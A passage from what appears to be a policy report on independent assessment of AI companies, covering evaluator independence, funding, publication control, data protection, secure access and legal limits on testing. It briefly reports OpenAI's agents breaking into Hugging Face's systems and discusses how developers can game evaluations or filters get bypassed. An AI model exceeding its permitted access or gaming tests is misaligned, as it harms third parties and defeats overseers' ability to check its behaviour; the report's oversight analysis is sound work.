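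A company may have the power to approve an assessor's individual staff even if it did not choose the assessor. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same veto to keep out a known critic. A law should list the permitted grounds for rejection and require the company to explain each rejection to the regulator in writing.

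The EU's independence test for the European Commission's outside experts, set out in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, covers their contracts and other ties with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. That minimum period is short. If an engineer left an AI company in January 2026 and the Commission considered her for an evaluation in March 2027, it would not cover her old job.

Scientific journals often look back further. PNAS, for example, asks its authors about the previous 48 months (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). But a four-year rule would exclude many people who know how the largest models are built, because they learned it at the companies that build them. The Commission could look back four years for employment and one year for a small consulting contract.

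Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its checklist covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR answered "No" for simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, but the checklist did not require this.

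Ties to a competitor matter as well. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the assessment. Both examples show why a rule should cover competitors and job negotiations, and should say when disclosure is enough and when a person must step aside, though neither shows that anyone changed a finding. The main US heart associations, for instance, let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the relevant recommendations. Apollo Research excludes any staff member with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

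### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Main advantage | Main threat to independence | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Large staff, experience of checking records, can be sued for negligence | Sells other services to the same clients | Whether a company followed its own procedures |
| Specialist non-profit | Knows how to test advanced models | Needs the company's goodwill for access; staff move between the two | Dangerous capabilities, deception, safeguards |
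| University | Academics can publish without being invited back | Free computing credits, research grants and students' job prospects | Effects on users, bias, new test methods |
| Government institute | Legal powers, secure buildings, secret information about weapons | Follows government policy and may withhold results | National security risks |

The danger for accounting firms is familiar from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. US law now bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

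Accenture has a conflict of interest comparable to that of the accounting firms. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture makes money when businesses adopt the product that its subsidiary Faculty evaluates. Faculty's evaluators may be scrupulous, but American rules would normally forbid a financial auditor from having such a business relationship with a company it audits.

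No single kind of organisation can do every part of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract. An accounting firm could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, while a specialist non-profit repeats the most important ones.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its assessor, as Anthropic pays Accenture, but the assessor's income then depends on whether the company hires it again. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

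Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and a workspace. But Transluce still depends on donors, who can have interests too. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that takes donations should therefore publish its donors' large holdings in the companies it assesses.

With a pooled fund, every covered company pays a levy, and an independent body uses the money to hire assessors. If five developers each pay $10 million a year, one that receives a bad report still owes its $10 million and cannot direct any of it to a more lenient assessor. The weak point is the fund's board, since the companies that pay will want seats on it. Government funding avoids that problem but leaves assessors exposed to budget cuts, perhaps after their findings embarrass the government. A levy fixed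 in law for several years is probably the safest option.

If a legislature can't agree on a fund, it can still limit the damage from direct payment by requiring the company to pay the full fee even if it dislikes the report or ends the work early, and by banning bonuses that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

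### Who sets the questions

A company can get a reassuring answer from an honest assessor by asking a narrow question. For example, an assessor asked whether the company ran the tests in its safety plan may correctly answer yes, even if an engineer mentions in an interview that the tests miss a known fault. An assessor bound to the agreed question cannot pursue that fault.

An assessor with no limits on scope could spend months on a private interest or collect secrets unrelated to the risk. The law could list the minimum questions and let the assessor follow up evidence that bears on them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, so that they don't merely confirm results on tests the company selected.

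In Transluce's pilot, the assessor can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes refusals visible and doesn't harm the company if they are reasonable, though it doesn't give Transluce the missing evidence. Any law could include the same requirement.

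Readers also need to know how much an assessor had to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a wider look at how the company manages risk. The third and fourth are not feasible yet, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

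### How long access lasts

Short access limits what an assessor can find, and uncertainty about future access may make it less willing to report its findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The pilot's six weeks run from early December to mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report while negotiating the next project. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not address developers' use of future access as leverage over assessors.

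Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its risks as the staff do. US law addresses this problem in financial audits by requiring a new lead partner after five years.

A fixed term of, say, three years would help with both problems if the company could end it early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and the assessor could appeal. The assessor would then not need the company's goodwill during the term, and a rule against immediate renewal would remove most of the temptation to seek it as the term ended.

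The findings may go out of date much sooner. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose regular in-depth audits, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks on the deployed system in between.

### Who controls publication

Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

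According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. New firms need its approval for their reports until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it wants to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

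Anthropic's right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. It also applies to the newcomers, who have the least bargaining power. OpenAI's position is better because readers can at least learn that something is missing, but OpenAI still decides what counts as secret.

That decision is difficult because, as another of Reuters' sources pointed out, what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. If an evaluator finds that a filter fails on requests above a certain length, the company has a good reason to remove the exact length, which would help attackers and perhaps competitors. It has no such reason to remove the fact that the filter fails on long requests. Someone other than the company should decide what to remove.

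In Transluce's pilot, a dispute over redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is more serious because the public can't test those models and depends on evaluators for information about them.

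Companies also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers could fix, from behavioural flaws. Transluce warns the developer of a security vulnerability before publishing it. Delay is much harder to justify when a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw. A law could allow a delay of up to 90 days for security vulnerabilities, which is common in cybersecurity, and a much shorter one for other flaws.

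The negotiators also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Observers would deter theft but discourage staff from speaking openly. Exclusivity would tie each evaluator to one company and prevent it from comparing safeguards across the industry. Secure rooms and other confidentiality technology could reduce the risk of leaks with less harm to evaluators' independence.

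Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. A law can turn this into a procedure:

1. The assessor sends the company a draft.
2. The company has ten working days to correct facts and request redactions on grounds listed in the law.
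3. The regulator rules on any redaction that the assessor disputes.
4. The assessor publishes the report with every cut marked, and the regulator keeps the full version.

### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

Outside assessors can investigate an incident without legal backing if the company agrees. Researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated, with OpenAI's consent, how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under California's SB 53, because that law defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

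| Choice | Terms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Two outside organisations, admitted by OpenAI | Expert investigators, but OpenAI could have refused them |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Weak, because an investigation often turns up questions nobody expected |
| Duration | Three researchers for six days | Very short for more than a thousand records of the agents' activity |
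| Access | No queries to the main model involved | Weak, because they could not test their explanation |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Weak, because nearly everything they saw was non-public |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that the six days were split across three visits. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions marked in the report, and they praised the access they had received.

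Their openness about the edits makes the report more credible, but readers can't tell what the changes in emphasis were. Unlike correcting a wrong date, moving a criticism from the first page to the tenth can change what the public takes from a report. Publishing OpenAI's comments next to the final text would have let readers judge the changes for themselves. Radar Digital's account of the terms also doesn't mention payment, and any such report should say whether money changed hands.

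The investigation was still much better than an internal inquiry alone, because outsiders read the records and put their names to the conclusions. An investigation like this is a reasonable minimum for a company acting voluntarily, but a legal mandate should also let investigators add questions, extend their stay and rerun the model in a closed environment.

### When the government keeps the results

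Government assessors don't depend on company fees, but they can be just as secretive. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, was ordered to pause its public reports. The White House has still not published its framework for reviewing advanced models.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records about the framework. Hale reported on the case on 3 September, including the allegation that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus wrote on 15 September that almost nobody knew what the framework contained (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The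 Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some secrecy is justified, because a company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Neither reason justifies keeping the rules of the review secret. A government can publish which models it examined, which risks it looked for, how long it took and whether it asked for changes, without revealing any prompts. Without that information, outsiders can't tell a strict review from a formality, or check whether officials treat a political ally's company like any other. A law that appoints a government institute should set a deadline for publishing this information and let a court review any decision to withhold it.

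### Who can afford to assess

An organisation that can't pay for an assessment gains little from fair rules on appointment and publication. Apollo Research's pilot will take six people four months. Assuming pay and overheads of $20,000 per person per month, staff alone will cost $480,000. Few universities or rights groups could spend that much on one assessment of one company, and hardly any in poorer countries could.

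*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, it identifies who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to models). It also assesses how far the African participants could choose, run, publish and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

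| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside institutions | Outside institutions | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outside institutions | 1 | Minimal |
| African-led | Outside institutions | 3 | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African-led | 1 | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |
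| African-led | None used | 2 | Limited to critique or analysis |

Teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control its infrastructure had at most partial independence. IrokoBench, for example, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing power, and Masakhane's Uhura tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis. The two highly independent projects, on speech recognition and on sentiment in South African languages, did not need an AI company's permission. A team that wanted to test ChatGPT would depend on OpenAI for access no matter how much computing power it owned.

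Lack of money was not always the obstacle. The South African sentiment project had no outside funding and used university hardware and some paid cloud services. A Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet the African hospitals that supplied scans had no part in its design or analysis. The hospitals lacked specialist staff and a say in the project more than they lacked equipment.

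Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, labelled and analysed Swahili answers in the second test and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, which Singapore and the UK led. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth alone doesn't explain which countries ran the models. The records also don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

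The division of work may have affected quality. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools, so the people best placed to notice mistakes had little power to correct them. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the test. They also call for multi-year funding and access. Kenya's institute could then rerun its fraud tasks whenever a company updates its model, without waiting for another country to organise an exercise.

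## Protecting trade secrets, personal data and security

Companies most often object to outside access on the grounds that the material is a trade secret, contains personal data, or would be dangerous to release. CCIA's *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023), a submission from a technology trade association, appeals to users' privacy, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. EU law protects all of these as fundamental rights, and any of the companies' objections can be sound. A regulator can distinguish a sound objection from a pretext by asking what harm the specific request would cause and whether a safeguard short of refusal would prevent it.

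The EU's delegated regulation on researcher access contains a similar test. When a company objects on grounds of security or confidentiality, the regulator must consider whether the company has substantiated its claim, how likely and severe the harm is, and how far the planned access arrangements already reduce it. A company that called its weekly number of conversations about suicide a trade secret would have to explain how a competitor could profit from the number and why a secure environment wouldn't protect it. It would find it much easier to justify keeping the exact settings of its filters secret.

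### Trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law uses a very similar test. Model weights and unpublished training methods usually meet these conditions, but a system prompt that users have extracted from a chatbot and posted online may not.

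*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why companies guard such information. Better architectures and training methods produce the same performance with less computing power, so a competitor who learned them would save money. Some motives deserve less sympathy. Secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims, and secrecy about versions lets it submit one model for testing and sell another. Giving each version an arbitrary ID would prevent that substitution without revealing how the model works.

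A trade secret doesn't block access that a law requires. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, people may lawfully acquire, use or disclose a secret where EU or national law requires or allows it. A company can therefore give secrets to the AI Office when the Office uses its powers under the AI Act, or to a vetted researcher whose request the regulator has approved. Receiving them does not entitle the researcher to publish them. The directive also protects people who disclose a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Where no law requires it, access depends on a contract, which the company can decline to sign.

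The European Commission's implementing regulation on AI evaluations sets terms under which outsiders can read even a rival's secrets. A company that faces a fine may see the Commission's file, which can include other businesses' confidential documents. A few named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company read these documents unredacted. They may not share the contents with their client or use them outside the case. They must report any job they take with the company or a competitor up to three years after the investigation. The Commission can still withhold a document if the likely harm outweighs its importance for the defence. If these terms are safe enough for experts hired by a competitor, they should usually be safe enough for an independent assessor.

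### Chat logs under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and deleting names often does not make data anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. A chatbot user who mentions their job as a midwife, a recent divorce and the name of a village may be just as easy to recognise.

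The company and the researchers each need their own legal basis for handling personal data. When a regulator orders disclosure under the Digital Services Act, the company's basis is its legal duty to comply, as the European Commission confirms in the recitals to the delegated regulation, so the company can't refuse on the grounds that the GDPR forbids disclosure. Researchers can rely on a task in the public interest or on a legitimate interest. Handling chats about health, religion or politics needs a further justification, because such data has special protection under the GDPR. The delegated regulation provides one for the company, and researchers can look for one in EU or national law on scientific research.

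Voluntary sharing is harder to justify. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a draft, presume that genuine research is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. The company must still have a legal basis, and for health data it needs a suitable law or the users' explicit consent. A company may therefore be right to cite privacy when it refuses a voluntary request, even though the same objection would fail against a legal order.

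The GDPR also requires data minimisation, so researchers receive only the data they need to answer their question. They must use anonymous data if it is sufficient. If it is not, the next choice is pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and account numbers and the key is stored separately. Researchers may use directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate.

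The same file can be personal data for the company and anonymous for researchers who have no realistic means of identifying anyone in it. The EU's highest court accepted this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. But it also held that an organisation must tell people which recipients will get their data, even if those recipients can't identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says a contract forbidding researchers to identify users doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only complement technical protection.

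These rules may still change. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Commission included its own reading of the judgment in a package of proposed amendments, and that the Council of the EU rejected that reading in February 2026. The German law firm SKW Schwarz reported in July that talks on the GDPR amendments were continuing.

Before sharing sensitive chats on any scale, the parties should carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires where the risk to people is likely to be high. The assessment describes what will happen to the data, why this is necessary, what the risks are and how the project will reduce them. The EDPB wants researchers to consider stigma and discrimination as well as leaks, including the effects on relatives and friends whom a user mentions and who never agreed to appear in the chats.

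### Security

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without filters or retrain it for harmful purposes. This is a good reason to keep weights off assessors' own computers, but not to refuse internal access altogether, because assessors can do most of the same work on the company's machines.

Outsiders can also copy part of a model without breaking in. They can train another model on large numbers of its answers, or use its output probabilities to work out its architecture. Bucknall and colleagues think that contracts with assessors could plausibly control the risk from sharing probabilities, and that software might one day detect the systematic queries that such attacks require.

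Leaked vulnerabilities are the most immediate danger, because an attacker who learns which requests get past a filter can use them the same day. Assessors' notes on these vulnerabilities are as sensitive as the company's documents. A company can reasonably demand encrypted storage, background checks and a delay before technical details become public.

A developer that objects to access on security grounds should specify what could leak and how. Sharing a few thousand chat logs doesn't expose the model's weights, so a general appeal to security isn't a sufficient reason to refuse a request for them.

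### Safeguards from lightest to heaviest

Redaction is the cheapest safeguard and is routine for any legal department. The company blacks out names, figures or passages before it hands over a document. The assessor can't learn what was removed, or whether the company had a good reason to remove it, unless someone independent reviews the redactions. Redaction works less well on conversations. Software finds most phone numbers but may miss details that together identify someone, such as being the only divorced midwife in a village.

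Aggregate statistics are inexpensive to produce and protect individual conversations by replacing them with totals, but they can reveal more than they seem to. If one table shows that 41 users in a town discussed suicide and another shows that 40 of them were under 80, anyone who knows the town's only chatbot user aged 80 or over can learn that this person discussed suicide. Recalculating the figures without one person's data can expose this problem. If an observer can learn something about that person only from the original version, the figures are not safe. Companies can merge small groups or add a little random noise, which hardly changes a total of 5,000 but hides any one person. The assessor still can't read the conversations to check whether the company classified them correctly.

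With remote querying, the model or data stays on the company's servers and the assessor sends questions. For models, an API is already the normal method. For data, researchers can send analysis code, which the company runs, returning only the results. In one proposed system, the company must read and approve all the code first. Remote querying protects weights and raw records at moderate cost, but the assessor can't browse, and so may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

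A secure room lets an assessor read sensitive documents on site without taking copies. Courts and competition authorities have long used such rooms. The costs are mostly travel and staff time. The assessor can't run software on the documents, check a passage again at home or show it to a colleague who wasn't there.

Supervised computing environments allow proper analysis without releasing the data. Researchers log in to a closed system, work with the records there and take out only results that a checker has approved. Statistics offices have used this method for many years, but someone has to pay for the machines and the checkers. The delegated regulation requires the operator to give each researcher an individual login, prevent unauthorised copying, keep access logs and provide enough computing power for the project. A company may run the environment itself, but an outside operator is better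 because the company could otherwise watch what the researchers look for.

### Assessors need secrecy too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators' tests need protection as much as companies' models do. They describe a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the evaluator and the company each need to know something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator needs details of the filters, while the company wants to watch the tests to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

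If the company sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, and later scores will no longer measure how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Questions about cyberattacks may also be dangerous themselves. Even knowing the scoring method can help a company improve its score without fixing the fault the test is meant to find. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which would have been harder had it known the test conditions less precisely.

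Most outside tests run through the AI company's API, where the company can record every question. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set back. Some companies offer not to store customers' queries, but an assessor can't easily verify that they keep to this. Private assessors, unlike the European Commission, have no right to have logging switched off.

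Keeping evaluators' methods secret from the developer can make an audit less effective. Anthropic said after an early outside audit that it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give evaluators more access and information, and that some duplicated work may be worth accepting to keep evaluators independent. They also warn that a badly written mandate could go too far in the evaluators' favour and endanger the model's security. A neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material is probably the most practical answer today, if both sides trust it.

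### Cryptographic audits

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a result came from the stated model while keeping the weights secret. This would also rule out the swapped answers that auditors' probes detected poorly.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built such a system, called ZkAudit. It works in four steps:

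1. The company publishes digital fingerprints of its training data and final weights. Nobody can read the data from them, and the company can't change the data later without a mismatch.
2. It publishes a proof that training on this data produced these weights.
3. An auditor asks a question in the form of a program, such as whether any training image closely resembles a photographer's work.
4. The company runs the program on the same data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

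Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. The researchers estimated what the audits would cost on rented cloud computers.

| Audit | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item unfairly low? Answer to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
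| Copyright or demographic check of about 1,000 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if its inputs or settings were different? | $8,456 |

The second audit costs 25 times as much as the first because it needs 14,979 samples instead of 600. The last audit is expensive because it proves the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its cost with the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit, but the comparison understates the cost of the AI audit because their figure leaves out the people who design it and interpret the results.

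The models were also small. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect tampering with the training data that happens before the company fingerprints it. Bucknall and colleagues add that the company sees the whole audit, so the method protects the company's secrets but not the auditor's.

For language models with tens of billions of parameters, proofs still took far too much computing power in April 2026, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper favours secure hardware, in which a protected part of a chip runs the test and signs a statement of which model it used and under what conditions. This is much faster, but everyone has to trust the chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits that shouldn't depend on trust in hardware, spot checks for systems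 that answer a constant stream of requests, and secure chips where everyone is willing to trust them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer work on making proofs of training practical for larger networks, but regulators shouldn't yet write rules that depend on it.

### A worked example: chatbot users in distress

Suppose a team at a public university wants to know how often a chatbot directs people who mention suicide to suitable help, and whether it does so less often in long conversations. The Digital Services Act covers the chatbot, and the team asks for 1,200 conversations.

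If the company supplies only conversations that its distress filter flagged, the study will leave out everyone the filter missed. But if one unflagged conversation in 1,000 involves suicide, researchers would have to read about 1,000 at random to find one. The team therefore takes 900 flagged conversations and has software search 300,000 unflagged ones, which should contain about 300 relevant cases. Researchers read only the unflagged conversations that the software identifies. The impact assessment must also justify the search, because the software processes the conversations of many people who have nothing to do with the study.

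The team asks for pseudonymised records rather than anonymous data, because it has to read the conversations, and removing every recognisable detail would destroy their meaning.

| Log field | What the team receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Text, with names, addresses and contact details masked | Shows how the user expressed distress |
| Chatbot's replies | Full text, with the same masking | The subject of the study |
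| Account number | A random code used only in this project | Links a user's conversations without naming the user |
| Time | Month, order of messages and minutes between them | The exact time could help identify someone |
| Location | Country | Crisis lines differ by country |
| Age | Under 18, 18 to 24, or 25 and over, if known | Shows whether minors get worse help |
| Filter result and any crisis notice | In full | Shows whether the safeguard worked |
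| Model and system prompt | Version codes | Shows changes over time without revealing the prompt |
| Email, IP address, device and payment details | Nothing | The study doesn't need them |

The analysis runs in a supervised environment at a public data centre that neither the company nor the team controls. If the company ran the environment, it could see the team's search terms and adjust the chatbot in response before the study ended. The environment has no internet connection. The team can install an open-weight model there to help sort the conversations, but must not send any text to an outside AI service.

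Only statistics, analysis code without any data in it, and invented examples may leave the secure environment. Real quotations stay inside, even short ones, because a friend of the user might recognise them or find them in a screenshot online. A checker confirms that every published group contains at least 10 users. Grouping by 10 countries, three age groups and five model versions would create 150 groups with an average of eight conversations each, so most would have too few users. Grouping only by age and version would create 15 groups with an average of 80 conversations each.

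The company keeps the key to the codes until the project ends, so that it can respond if a user asks it to delete their data. If a researcher comes across someone who still seems to be in immediate danger, the team can't contact that person, but the data centre can pass the code to the company, which can use the key to contact them. The team, the company and an ethics board should agree in advance when to do this and who decides, because a user who confided in a chatbot may not want a stranger to get in touch.

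## Testing a system without the company's permission

Researchers who have not been granted access can use the product as customers, but they see only what other customers see, and the company's terms prohibit some of the most useful tests.

### Methods that need no granted access

In manual testing, a person types questions into the product and saves the replies. This works well for studying long conversations, but a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, and people tend to share the worst ones. Even if 50 questions produce no failure, the true failure rate could be about 6%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tries.

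Many chatbots also adjust their answers to the user's earlier conversations, location and subscription, so a researcher who has spent weeks asking about eating disorders may get different replies than a new user would. It helps to start each test in a fresh conversation with memory switched off, and to record the date, account type and settings.

Automated queries, usually through a paid API, give a reliable failure rate only if the system stays the same during the study. Suppose a researcher asks for career advice for 1,000 men on Monday and 1,000 women on Thursday, and the company updates the model on Wednesday. The effect of the update will look like sex discrimination. Sending the questions in random order prevents this. The researcher can also repeat the same 20 questions every day, because a sudden change in the answers suggests that the company has changed the system.

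An average over all kinds of use can hide a problem in one of them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use the same models as software developers, but in very different ways.

Test accounts imitate particular users. For example, a researcher could set up ten accounts with a stated age of 15 and ten with a stated age of 30, send the same messages from all of them, and compare the replies. This can show whether the product protects teenagers better than it protects adults. However, real teenagers don't follow a script, and they may use the product for months. Companies also try out new features on random groups of users, so identical accounts can get different replies. If each account sends 100 messages, the study has 2,000 replies but only 20 accounts, which may be too few to separate the effect of age from other differences between accounts.

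Scraping means using a program to copy what a website displays. It works best when the AI system's output is public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts many of its images openly on X, so outsiders could estimate how many sexualised images it produced. Most chatbots show a reply only to the person who asked. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that this gives AI developers more control over outside research than social media companies have. Researchers can scrape conversations that users have chosen to publish, but these are likely to be unusually funny or alarming.

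Data donation gives a better view of private use. Volunteers download their own conversation history, which EU data protection law generally entitles them to, or install a browser extension that records what they see. But volunteers differ from other users. If 10% of users ask a chatbot about their health, and those users are twice as likely as others to donate, health questions will appear in the histories of 18% of donors. Donors may also delete embarrassing conversations first, and the conversations they keep can contain details about friends who never agreed to take part.

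These methods rarely show how many people a problem affects. Suppose a chatbot recommends too high a dose of a children's painkiller in answer to 3% of test questions. That could mean five parents a week or 50,000, depending on how many ask. The researcher should report "3% of our test questions" and avoid implying that 3% of parents are affected.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The first legal obstacle is the terms of service, which users accept when they open an account. A consumer group that asks a chatbot about refund rights is unlikely to break these terms, but a researcher who checks whether the chatbot will write hate speech may break them, even if it refuses every time.

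Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models. In their documents, companies often expressed support for independent research without explaining when a test would be acceptable. The image generator Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

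A company can enforce its terms without going to court by closing a user's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The company gave no warning or reason, and the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Opening a new account was difficult because companies also block credit cards and email addresses.

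Losing an account can stop a researcher's other projects too. Longpre et al. say that some researchers therefore choose less sensitive subjects, or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research, so it can't show how common the problem is.

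A company can cut off researchers' access even when volunteers donate the data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to collect political advertisements.

### Computer misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access granted. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. An AI company could argue that it authorised normal use of its chatbot but not attempts to make the chatbot misbehave.

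US courts have made it harder to argue that breaking a website's terms violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the Act merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination using fake profiles would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking the websites' terms. A researcher who uses somebody else's password, or returns after a ban, has a much weaker defence.

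Testers who don't violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022 a US appeals court found that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy gives AI researchers limited protection. It defines such research as work on security flaws, which doesn't clearly include tests for bias or bad medical advice. The department can also change the policy, which does not bind companies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

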